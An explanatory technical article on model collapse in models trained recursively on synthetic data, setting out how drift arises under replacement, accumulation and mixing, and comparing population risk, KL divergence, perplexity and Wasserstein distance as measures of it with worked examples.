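# Wasserstein distance and population risk as measures of drift in models trained on synthetic data

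## How does training on synthetic data make a model drift?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples in its training set. Its output is called synthetic data, while real data are those that people wrote, photographed or measured. Synthetic data now reach the training sets of later models partly by accident, because developers gather training data from the web and models produce a growing share of it. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found pictures from several earlier image generators in LAION-5B, a large image collection used to train the generator Stable Diffusion. Other developers use synthetic data on purpose, because real data are scarce (in medicine, for instance) or because synthetic records protect people's privacy. Either way, a model may learn from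 the output of an earlier model, which itself learned from the output of a still earlier one. Models along such a chain can drift, meaning that they move away from the data the first model learned from.

### The loop

A data distribution gives a probability to every possible piece of data. In a toy language of three words, "the" might have probability 0.6, "cat" 0.39 and "axolotl" 0.01. A developer can't see these probabilities and must estimate them from a sample, say 1,000 words drawn from the distribution. A model of the toy language can do this by counting. If "axolotl" turns up 7 times in the 1,000 words, the model gives it probability 0.007. A real language model uses a neural network instead of a table of counts, and it estimates something far more complicated, the probability of each next word given the words before it. But both models estimate a distribution and then draw new samples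 from the estimate.

Call the distribution behind the original data the real distribution, $P$. Generation 1 is a model fitted to a sample from $P$, and $Q_1$ is the distribution from which that model draws. Now sample from $Q_1$ and fit a new model to the sample, which gives $Q_2$. Sample from $Q_2$, fit again, and so on, with one generation for each round of fitting and sampling. (Papers number the rounds differently. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, start from "model 0", so their generation 9 is generation 10 in the count used here.)

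The first estimate is 0.007 instead of 0.01. We can't detect this error from a sample from $Q_1$, so the second fit targets 0.007 and adds its own error.

### What goes into each training set

How far a model drifts depends on what its training set contains besides synthetic data. Suppose the original dataset holds 1,000 real sentences. Under *replacement*, each generation trains only on samples from the previous model. Under *accumulation*, each generation trains on the 1,000 real sentences and all the synthetic data generated so far. Under *mixing*, each generation trains on fresh real data and samples from the previous model in fixed proportions. The share of real data is called the real-data fraction, α, and is 0.2 in this example.

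| | Generation 3 trains on | Real share, generation 3 | Real share, generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1,000 sentences from $Q_2$ | 0% | 0% |
| Accumulation | 1,000 real sentences, 1,000 from $Q_1$, 1,000 from $Q_2$ | 33% | 10% |
| Mixing, α = 0.2 | 200 fresh real sentences, 800 from $Q_2$ | 20% | 20% |

The percentages don't show that accumulation keeps the same 1,000 real sentences in every generation, while mixing brings in new ones. By generation 10, the mixing chain has used 2,800 different real sentences.

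Much of the early theory assumed replacement, which keeps every training set the same size and so makes generations easy to compare, but describes practice poorly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that data accumulate, and cites Meta's Llama language models, whose training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats pure replacement as a worst case that is unlikely in practice. Pure accumulation is also pessimistic, because it assumes that no new real data arrive after the first batch.

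Hybrids exist too. One that probably comes closer to a web crawl is the set-up of Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*: old data stay, each new batch contains both fresh real samples and synthetic ones, and the fitting procedure does not distinguish between them. (Their α is the synthetic share, the reverse of the α used here.)

### Where the errors come from

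Shumailov and colleagues list three sources of error. The main one, which they call statistical approximation error, comes from finite samples. A probability estimated from a thousand words will be somewhat inaccurate, and the error shrinks only as the sample grows.

Functional expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the real distribution. An example is a single Gaussian (the bell curve) fitted to data from two Gaussians. Suppose half the data cluster around −4 and half around +4, each cluster with variance 1. The best-fitting single Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 17. It puts about 19% of its probability between −1 and 1, where only about 0.1% of the real data lie, and more data would not improve the fit. On its own, this error happens only once, because the second generation fits a Gaussian to data that came from a Gaussian and, with unlimited samples, recovers the same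 mean and variance.

The remaining source, functional approximation error, comes from the learning procedure. The training algorithm may favour some solutions over others, or the objective may optimise for something other than matching the data. This error would persist even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, and it can recur in every generation.

A procedure that errs in the same direction every generation does more damage than one whose errors are random. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) analyses a case in which each generation estimates the mean of a Gaussian from $n$ samples and the procedure adds $1/\sqrt{n}$ to every estimate. If the variance is 1 and $n$ stays fixed, the random errors partly cancel and typically total $\sqrt{T/n}$ after $T$ generations. The added terms all have the same sign, so they total $T/\sqrt{n}$. With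 $n = 100$ and $T = 100$, the random errors typically total 1 and the added terms total 10.

Many developers also add a distortion on purpose by sampling in a way that favours typical outputs, because these tend to look better. Alemohammad and colleagues call this sampling bias. It makes the next training set narrower than the model distribution, even before the next model is fitted.

### How a rare outcome vanishes

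Finite sampling alone can make rare outcomes disappear. Shumailov and colleagues isolate this effect with a discrete distribution, like the toy language above. Their model is an exact table of the frequencies in its training set, so the other two errors cannot occur.

Take an outcome of probability $p$ and draw $M$ samples. One draw misses the outcome with probability $1-p$, so all $M$ draws miss it with probability

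$$(1-p)^M,$$

a formula that Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, applies to words in a body of text. Now let $p = 1/M$, so that the outcome should turn up once on average. The chance of missing it altogether is 34.9% for $M = 10$ and 36.6% for $M = 100$, and it approaches $1/e$, about 37%, as $M$ grows. Under replacement a miss is final. The table gives the outcome probability zero, the model never produces it, and no later training set can contain it.

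Survivors face the same lottery again in the next round. When $M$ is large, the number of copies of a rare outcome follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly, and each copy's line of descendants dies out more or less independently of the others. If $x_t$ is the chance that the outcome is missing from $Q_t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = e^{x_t - 1}, \qquad x_1 = e^{-1}.$$

This gives 37% for generation 1, 53% for generation 2, 63% for generation 3 and 84% for generation 10. Common words last much longer. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the time until a word vanishes grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original data. By their bound, a word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations.

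Rare words can disappear without any pressure against them. Riis shows that a word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next. The outcome of probability $1/M$ survives the first draw in 63% of cases, and in those cases it has 1.58 copies on average instead of 1. That surplus exactly balances the cases where it has none. Population geneticists have long studied this process under the name genetic drift. Replacement on a table of word counts is their Wright–Fisher model, in which gene variants disappear from a finite population through chance alone.

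If the process runs long enough, only one outcome remains, and an outcome with original probability $q$ has probability $q$ of being the one that remains. The probability $1-q$ that the *Nature* paper gives for losing an outcome is therefore the chance of losing it eventually, not in a single round.

With accumulation, the original sentences never leave the pool, so a word that occurs in them can become rare but cannot disappear from the table. If the original sample missed the word, accumulation will not recover it, but fresh real data can. When a fraction α = 0.2 of the $M$ samples in each generation is fresh, those samples include an outcome of probability $1/M$ about 18% of the time, so a lost outcome returns after five or six generations on average (and may then disappear again).

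### One run and many runs

The loop is random at two levels. Within one run, meaning one sequence of generations, each $Q_t$ is a definite distribution, but the samples drawn from it vary. Across runs, $Q_t$ also varies because it depends on every sample drawn before it. Restarting the chain from the same $P$ will give a different $Q_{10}$.

The average over many runs can differ greatly from every individual run. Seddik and colleagues show that in their model of next-word prediction, the average of $Q_t$ over runs equals $P$ at every generation, yet under replacement every run ends up repeating a single word forever. Suresh and colleagues plotted 25 runs of a coin that starts with a 20% chance of heads, with 100 tosses per generation. In every run, the estimated chance of heads went to 0% or 100%. In theory, a fifth of such runs end at 100%, which keeps the average at 20%.

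The average error can also exaggerate how far a typical model drifts. Xu and colleagues started with a Gaussian whose true variance was 1 and re-estimated the variance for 500 generations, using 100 samples in each. They repeated this 10,000 times. More than 70% of the runs lost nearly all their spread, finishing with a variance of 0.05 or less, yet the average squared error exceeded 12,000. At most a handful of runs produced most of that error. The largest final variance was above 10,000, and one such run alone adds about 10,000 to the average. Xu and colleagues think the average gives limited guidance because a developer trains only one chain of models.

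### The name "model collapse"

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, for the process in which the tails of the real distribution (its improbable parts) disappear. They took it from "mode collapse", a failure in which generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, get stuck on a small set of outputs. They wrote on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that they had first chosen "model dementia" but dropped it after objections from a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia. Alemohammad and colleagues proposed a rival name, Model Autophagy Disorder, after mad cow disease.

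The *Nature* version, published in July 2024, lists three sources of error where the preprint had two. It also distinguishes early collapse, in which the model loses the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which the model's distribution barely resembles the real one and often has much less variance. Other authors have since defined collapse differently.

### Why drift needs a measure

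The word "drift" is imprecise because it can refer to several kinds of error. Suppose the real distribution is the heights of adults. One model might get everything right except the average, which it puts 5 cm too high. Another might have the right average but half the spread. A third might miss rare cases by never producing anyone taller than two metres, and a fourth might occasionally produce a person three metres tall, which no real adult is.

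Real training loops show all of these faults, often together. When Alemohammad and colleagues analysed a Gaussian under replacement, its centre wandered while its spread shrank to zero. Spread can also grow. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model produced increasingly scattered samples when only 10% of its training data in each generation was fresh and real. Shumailov and colleagues saw invention when they gave a small language model a passage about medieval church towers. By generation 9, the model continued the passage with a list of jackrabbits, including blue-tailed ones.

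Which model of height has drifted furthest depends on how much weight each fault is given. Population risk and Wasserstein distance weigh the faults differently. Population risk is a model's expected loss on real data, and Wasserstein distance measures how far the model's probability must move, at minimum, to match the real distribution.

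## What does population risk measure?

A loss function scores a model on one piece of data, and a lower score is better. For a model that predicts house prices, the loss might be the squared difference between the predicted price and the actual one. For a language model it is usually the log loss, $-\log Q(x)$, which is small when the model gave the text $x$ a high probability. Population risk is the average of this score over the real distribution:

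$$R_P(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\ell(Q, x)\right].$$

The "population" is everything the data could have contained, as opposed to the sample a developer has. Since nobody knows the population's distribution $P$, developers estimate population risk by averaging the loss over a test set of real data kept out of training.

### Why training loss is no substitute

Suppose the toy language of three words has gone through replacement until only "the" remains in the training set. The model then gives "the" probability 1, so its loss is zero on both the training set and any new synthetic sample. Its population risk is infinite, because real text still contains "cat", to which the model gives probability zero. Well before this extreme, synthetic data become easier to predict as they become narrower, so training loss can fall from one generation to the next while population risk rises.

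Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, keep these quantities apart in a study of image classifiers trained on a mixture of real and generated pictures. They write $R_P$ for the risk on real pictures, $R_G$ for the risk on the generator's distribution $G$, and use a separate symbol for the average loss on the training mixture. For a loss between 0 and $M$,

$$|R_P(f) - R_G(f)| \le M\, d_{TV}(P, G).$$

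Here $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $G$ assign to any one event. If this distance is 0.1, a classifier that mislabels 5% of generated pictures mislabels at most 15% of real ones. Log loss has no upper limit $M$, so the gap in the toy language can be infinite.

### Squared loss: noise plus excess risk

Even the best possible model usually has some risk. Let each real example consist of inputs $x$ and a number $y$ to predict, and let $m(x)$ be the average of $y$ at a given $x$. For any predictor $f$, write $y - f(x)$ as $(y - m(x)) + (m(x) - f(x))$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because $y - m(x)$ averages to zero at every $x$. That leaves

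$$\mathbb{E}(y - f(x))^2 = \mathbb{E}(y - m(x))^2 + \mathbb{E}(m(x) - f(x))^2.$$

The first term on the right is irreducible noise, which is the same for every model. The second is the excess risk.

In linear regression $y = w^\top x + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ at every $x$. A model with estimated coefficients $\hat w$ misses the average by $(\hat w - w)^\top x$, so its population risk is

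$$\sigma^2 + (\hat w - w)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat w - w), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}_P[x x^\top].$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the real inputs if their means are zero. It determines how much an error in each coefficient adds to the risk. For example, if two uncorrelated inputs have variances 4 and 0.01 and both coefficients are off by 0.5, the first error adds 1 to the risk and the second adds 0.0025.

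This weighting matters when the training inputs are synthetic, because $\Sigma$ still has to come from the real ones. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives the average excess risk for a regression with $d$ inputs and $n$ training examples whose covariance is $\Sigma_{syn}$:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n - d - 1}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma\, \Sigma_{syn}^{-1}\right),$$

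where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With $n = 103$, two uncorrelated inputs and every variance equal to 1, this comes to 0.02. If the synthetic variance of one input shrinks to 0.01, the excess risk rises to 1.01. The training data then barely vary in a direction in which real data vary as much as ever, so they carry little information about that coefficient.

It helps to check whether a paper reports the whole risk or only the excess. In the example, when the excess risk doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, the test error rises only from 1.02 to 1.04. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) gives a limit on the growth of regression error that applies to the excess risk.

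### Log loss: entropy plus KL divergence

A generative model has no single number to predict, but its log loss splits in the same way. Add and subtract $\log P(x)$ inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[-\log Q(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[-\log P(x)]}_{H(P)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]}_{KL(P\|Q)}.$$

The entropy $H(P)$ is the risk of a model that matches $P$ exactly. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if $Q = P$, so it is the excess risk under log loss.

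The toy language, with probabilities 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, has an entropy of 0.72 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). A model that gives "axolotl" a probability of 0.007 instead of 0.01, and adds the difference to "cat", has an excess risk of only 0.0006 nats. If it gives "axolotl" a probability of zero, the excess risk is infinite.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) splits the loss of language models in the same way, token by token. The average loss equals the entropy of the next token given the preceding ones, plus the KL divergence between the real and predicted next-token distributions, averaged over contexts. The entropy falls as the context gets longer, because earlier words help to predict later ones. Losses measured with different context lengths therefore have different minimum possible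 values.

Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, which is the lowest average loss a model can reach. Arora and Goyal (2023) point out in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that the loss on a word doesn't show how much of it is entropy and how much is the model's error. Researchers can estimate entropy by extrapolation. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and Katz (2020) fitted curves to the losses of models of increasing size and took the level at which the curves flatten as the entropy. By this estimate, models with a billion parameters were nearly perfect on photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels.

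*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte from the losses of released models. The best of them, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached 0.682. With that floor, DeepSeek's excess risk is twice Kimi's, but it would be 3.5 times Kimi's if the true floor were 0.62. The difference between the two models' losses is 0.044 bits per byte in either case.

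$H(P)$ is the same for every generation, so on the same real data, any change in expected log loss is a change in KL divergence. A researcher can track this drift without knowing $H(P)$.

There is also a narrower meaning of excess risk. Kua and Song subtract the lowest risk within the class of models under study, not the lowest that any model could reach. Recall the single Gaussian fitted to two clusters at −4 and +4. No other single Gaussian does better, so its excess risk within the class is zero, yet its KL divergence from the real distribution is 0.72 nats. (The narrower meaning has its uses. Adding synthetic data cannot improve a classifier by more than the classifier's excess risk within its class.)

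### Perplexity

Papers on language models usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts real text as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. If perplexity rises from 20 to 30 over several generations, the log loss rises by

$$\log 30 - \log 20 = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41 \text{ nats per token},$$

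and so does the KL divergence per token. This adds up quickly over a text. A typical real passage of 100 tokens becomes $1.5^{100}$ times less probable, a factor of about $4 \times 10^{17}$.

Perplexity is always measured relative to a particular distribution of real data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common measure for AI developers and published OpenAI's record for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of held-out data from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from this record that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. These figures estimate changes in population risk when $P$ is the distribution of OpenAI's code. A model's risk could fall on that code and rise on other data, such as Welsh poetry.

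### Tail risk

The same thing can happen inside a single distribution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, define tail risk as the expected loss on real data from the tail, which they describe informally as real data with low probability. To calculate it, a researcher must decide what counts as the tail, perhaps the rarest 5% of examples or a known minority dialect. If the tail has probability $\tau$, then

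$$\text{population risk} = (1 - \tau) \times \text{risk on the rest} + \tau \times \text{tail risk}.$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, a 1-nat rise in tail risk adds only 0.05 nats to the population risk, and a small improvement elsewhere can cancel it.

In a hypothetical case, the first model produces rare examples 5% of the time, as often as they occur in reality, and a later model produces them only 1% of the time.

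| | Common examples (95%) | Rare examples (5%) | All real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
| Later model | 2.96 | 5.61 | 3.09 |
| Later model that also fits common examples better | 2.91 | 5.61 | 3.04 |

Each rare example has become five times less probable, which raises its loss by $\log 5 = 1.61$ nats. Common examples have become slightly more probable, which lowers the loss on each by 0.04 nats. Overall, the population risk rises by 0.04 nats, which is easy to overlook. If the later model also predicts common examples 0.05 nats better, for instance because it trained longer, the population risk falls below its starting value while the tail risk is 1.61 nats higher.

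Real chains can easily lose rare examples when training sets are small. The chains in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) train on pools of 128 examples, of which about six (5%) belong to a rare cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly forecast that, on a larger scale, models will lose part of the real tail as synthetic data accumulate alongside real data, though population risk will not grow without limit. They cannot tell how much of the tail will be lost or how fast.

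### Three quantities called "risk"

Theorems about repeated training often state that "the risk" diverges or stays bounded. The word has at least three meanings in this literature.

| What "risk" means | Formula | Average over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss on real data | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\ell(Q_t, x)]$ | Real data | Definition in Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Mean squared error of a parameter | $\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_t - \theta\rVert^2$ | Runs | Xu and colleagues |
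| Expected squared Wasserstein distance | $\mathbb{E}[W_2^2(P, Q_t)]$ | Runs | Shumailov and colleagues, 2023 preprint |

The squared error of a parameter is sometimes equivalent to expected loss. If a Gaussian has a known variance $\sigma^2$ and the model gets only the mean wrong, the KL divergence is the squared error of the mean divided by $2\sigma^2$. When the variance is wrong, the two measures can rank models differently. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the true variance was 1, a final variance of 0.05 has a squared error of 0.9, and one of 10,000 has a squared error of about 100 million. But under log loss, the first has an excess risk of 8.0 nats and the second only 4.1, because a model that is much too narrow gives most real data almost no probability.

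*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) also uses squared error, but measures it on the token probabilities. Sampling 1,000 words from the toy language produces an average squared error of 0.0005 in generation 1. Dropping "axolotl" and giving its share to "cat" produces an error of only 0.0002, so a rare word can disappear without changing this kind of risk much.

The use of "risk" for Wasserstein distance starts with the 2023 preprint, which writes the squared $W_2$ distance between the original Gaussian and the fitted one as $R$ and calls its expected value the risk due to finite sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues call this population risk, and they also use the name for test perplexity and for FID, a score for generated images that is a squared $W_2$ distance. Perplexity fits their definition, except that it is the exponential of an average loss. Wasserstein distance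 does not fit it well, because population risk averages scores computed separately for each real example, whereas how far probability must move to reach one example depends on where all the rest has to go.

The quantities also differ in whether they average over runs. Expected loss on real data is calculated for one model, so each run has its own value, which a researcher may or may not average over runs. The other two quantities in the table always include that average. For the coin with a 20% chance of heads, once every run of replacement has ended at 0% or 100%, the squared error is 0.04 in four-fifths of runs and 0.64 in the rest. The average is 0.16, although no single run has that error. Averaging the models before scoring them would give a coin with exactly a 20% chance of heads and an error of zero.

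Two papers may disagree about whether risk grows partly because they use different loss functions, and partly because one averages over runs while the other reports single runs. Both differences occur within the 2023 preprint. In its theorem, the squared $W_2$ distance of a Gaussian, averaged over runs, grows without limit under replacement if the sample size stays fixed. In its experiments, the perplexity of actual chains of language models levelled off, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, or 0.12 to 0.41 nats per token.

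## What does Wasserstein distance measure?

In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least effort. Wasserstein distance applies his question to probability. The real distribution is like a pile of sand with a total weight of 1, and the model distribution is like the ditch. The distance between them is roughly how far the sand travels on average when it is moved as efficiently as possible. Computer scientists call one version the earth mover's distance, and Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, think Wasserstein distance should be named after Kantorovich and Rubinstein instead.

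### From sand to a formula

A transport plan specifies how much mass moves from each point $x$ to each point $y$. Formally, it is a joint distribution $\gamma$ of two random variables, $X$ with distribution $P$ and $Y$ with distribution $Q$. The total mass leaving each point therefore equals the mass at that point under $P$, and the total mass arriving at each point equals the mass there under $Q$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes a plan as an instruction for reshaping one pile of sand into another.

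Monge required all the sand at one spot to go to the same destination, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose a collapsed model puts all its probability at 0, while half the real data lie at −1 and half at 1. To get from the model to the data, you have to split the mass at 0. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich allowed this in 1942, and with splitting there is always at least one plan: scatter every grain over the whole ditch in proportion to $Q$. This independent plan is usually wasteful, and the Wasserstein distances use the cheapest plan instead:

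$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_\gamma \mathbb{E}_\gamma\lVert X-Y\rVert, \qquad W_2(P,Q) = \left(\min_\gamma \mathbb{E}_\gamma\lVert X-Y\rVert^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

$W_1$ is the average distance moved. $W_2$ is the root of the average squared distance, so long moves weigh more heavily in it. Both have the same units as the data, for example centimetres if the data are heights. $W_2$ is never smaller than $W_1$, and the two are equal if all the mass moves equally far. ($W_1$ also has a "dual" formula, which uses functions instead of plans and connects it to expected loss.)

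Panaretos and Zemel (2018) point out in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* that any transport plan gives an upper bound on the distance, because the definition takes a minimum over all plans. A lower bound is harder to prove because it requires an argument about every possible plan.

Both distances are zero only if $P = Q$, are the same in both directions, and obey the triangle inequality, so a detour never shortens the trip. For a chain of models this gives

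$$W_2(P, Q_T) \le W_2(P, Q_1) + W_2(Q_1, Q_2) + \dots + W_2(Q_{T-1}, Q_T).$$

If each of ten generations moves the model by at most 0.1 in Wasserstein distance, then $Q_{10}$ is at most 1 away from the real distribution, a bound that is not guaranteed for KL divergence.

### A histogram with three bars

Suppose a distribution puts probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 on the points −1, 0 and 1. A model that loses both tails ends up with (0, 1, 0). The only possible transport plan moves 0.2 from each end to the middle. All of this mass travels a distance of 1, so $W_1 = 0.4$ and $W_2^2 = 0.4$.

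Now suppose the model keeps both tails but makes them lopsided, with (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Its left bar is 0.1 too low and its right bar is 0.1 too high, so a plan from the real distribution to the model has to move 0.1 from left to right. Here are two of the possible plans.

| Plan | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Move 0.1 from −1 to 1 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |
| Move 0.1 from −1 to 0, and another 0.1 from 0 to 1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

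Every plan has an average distance of at least 0.2, because a net 0.1 has to cross each of the two gaps between the bars. Both plans achieve this minimum, so $W_1 = 0.2$. Squaring the distances favors the plan with shorter moves, because one move of length 2 counts as 4, while two moves of length 1 count as only 2 in total. Every move on this grid has a whole-number length, so the average squared distance is also at least 0.2. The plan with shorter moves achieves this, so $W_2^2 = 0.2$.

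### One dimension: match the ranks

On a line, finding the best plan requires no search. Send the lowest 1% of $P$ to the lowest 1% of $Q$, the next 1% to the next 1%, and so on. If $F_P^{-1}(u)$ is the quantile function of $P$ (the value below which a share $u$ of the probability lies), then

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \left|F_P^{-1}(u) - F_Q^{-1}(u)\right| du, \qquad W_2^2 = \int_0^1 \left(F_P^{-1}(u) - F_Q^{-1}(u)\right)^2 du.$$

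To see why, take two starting points $a < b$ and two destinations $c < d$. If you send $a$ to $d$ and $b$ to $c$, the paths cross, and the squared cost exceeds that of the orderly pairing by

$$(a-d)^2 + (b-c)^2 - (a-c)^2 - (b-d)^2 = 2(b-a)(d-c) > 0.$$

So you can improve any plan with crossings by uncrossing them until the points are in the same order before and after. With plain distance, uncrossing never increases the total distance moved but sometimes leaves it unchanged, which is why the histogram had two equally good plans for $W_1$.

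In the lopsided histogram, the quantile functions differ by 1 for $u$ between 0.1 and 0.2 and again between 0.7 and 0.8, so both integrals equal 0.2. For two samples of equal size, you sort both lists and pair them in order. Points in two or more dimensions have no such order, so a computer usually has to search for the best plan.

### Gaussians: shift and rescale

Gaussians are an exception, because they have an exact formula in any number of dimensions. In one dimension it follows from the quantiles. A Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has the quantile function $\mu + \sigma z(u)$, where $z(u)$ belongs to the standard Gaussian. Subtract the quantile function of a second Gaussian to get $(\mu - \mu') + (\sigma - \sigma')z(u)$. Then square this and average over $u$. Since $z$ averages zero and $z^2$ averages 1, the cross term drops out:

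$$W_2^2 = (\mu - \mu')^2 + (\sigma - \sigma')^2.$$

The best plan moves each point $x$ to

$$T(x) = \mu' + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}(x - \mu).$$

Suppose real heights have mean 170 cm and standard deviation 10 cm, and the heights a model generates have mean 175 cm and standard deviation 5 cm. A real height of 190 cm is two standard deviations above the real mean, so it moves to 185 cm, which is two standard deviations above the model's mean. The squared Wasserstein distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, 25 + 25 = 50, so $W_2$ is 7.1 cm.

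With several dimensions, the means $m$ and $m'$ are vectors and the covariances $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$ are matrices. As Panaretos and Zemel give it, the formula becomes

$$W_2^2 = \lVert m - m'\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma + \Sigma' - 2\left(\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma'\Sigma^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right),$$

and the map is

$$T(x) = m' + A(x - m), \qquad A = \Sigma^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma'\Sigma^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

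Multiplying out shows that $A\Sigma A = \Sigma'$, so the moved points have the right covariance. Many other matrices would achieve this too, but $A$ stretches or shrinks the data along perpendicular axes without rotating them. Rotation would move the points farther than necessary. If you turn a round cloud of points by 90 degrees, for example, the points move but the distribution stays the same. Chewi and colleagues prove a general version, Brenier's theorem, which says that when $P$ has a density, the best plan for squared distance is always the gradient of a convex function. For a linear map, this means stretching or shrinking without rotation.

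If the coordinates are uncorrelated under both Gaussians, the trace is the sum of $(\sigma_i - \sigma_i')^2$ over the coordinates. Correlations also affect the trace. Suppose two measurements each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 in the real data, and a model reproduces each measurement's distribution but makes the two independent. Then $W_2^2$ is 0.42, although checking either measurement alone would reveal no error. Researchers apply the matrix formula to image features when they compute FID, as *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) describes.

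### A lower bound for other shapes

Real data are rarely Gaussian, but the formula is still useful. Matthias Gelbrich showed in 1990 that $W_2^2$ between any two distributions with these means and covariances is at least as large as the formula's value.

In one dimension the proof takes a few lines. Whatever the plan, let $c$ be the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ under it. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}(X - Y)^2 = (\mu - \mu')^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2c.$$

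The plan affects only $c$, which cannot exceed $\sigma\sigma'$ because no correlation exceeds 1. Substituting this maximum gives the Gaussian formula. *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (2025) sets out a similar argument for higher dimensions. A plan's cost depends only on means and covariances, so every plan between two arbitrary distributions has a Gaussian counterpart with the same cost. The minimum cost over Gaussian plans is therefore no greater than the minimum cost between the original distributions.

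The bound is exact when shifting and rescaling one distribution produces the other. In one dimension, this requires the two to have the same shape. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020) notes that in higher dimensions the bound is exact for elliptical distributions of the same type, such as two Gaussians.

For other shapes the gap can be large. In the earlier example, the two clusters around −4 and +4 together have the same mean (0) and variance (17) as the best-fitting Gaussian, so Gelbrich's bound is zero. But the true $W_2^2$ is about 2.9, because the Gaussian has a lot of mass near the middle that has to move out to the clusters.

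A large lower bound on $W_2$ proves that a model has drifted, but a small one doesn't rule drift out. Shumailov and colleagues used such a bound to prove drift in their 2023 preprint. They wanted a result for models of any shape, so they took Gelbrich's bound, dropped the covariance term and kept only the squared distance between the means. If that distance grows without limit, so does $W_2$. But this simplified bound cannot detect a loss of variety, because it is zero even for a model that always outputs the mean of the original data.

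### Shift, shrinkage and strays

The transport map makes it possible to say what each kind of drift costs. If a model loses all its spread but keeps the right mean, every real point $x$ has to travel to $\mu$. There is only one plan, and its cost is

$$W_2^2 = \mathbb{E}(X - \mu)^2 = \sigma^2,$$

whatever the shape of $P$. With several dimensions the cost is $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, the sum of the variances. A model with no variety at all is therefore exactly as far from the real distribution as one that has all the variety but whose mean is off by one standard deviation. This may seem lenient, given that the first model is useless for almost any purpose.

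Partial shrinkage produces an even smaller distance. A Gaussian model that has lost 10% of its standard deviation has $W_2 = 0.1\sigma$, so its squared distance is only 1% of the value at total collapse. Plotting $W_2^2$ instead of $W_2$ therefore shows very little change in the early generations of a slow collapse.

Shifts and growing spread have no such limit. The independent plan gives the upper bound $W_2^2 \le (\mu - \mu')^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma'^2$ for distributions of any shape. With $P$ fixed, $W_2$ can therefore grow without limit only if the distance between the means or the model's spread does too. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, where the true variance was 1, a run that ends with the right mean has $W_2^2 = 0.60$ if its variance is 0.05 and $W_2^2 = 9{,}801$ if its variance is 10,000. So lost variety alone cannot explain a theorem in which the average $W_2^2$ diverges.

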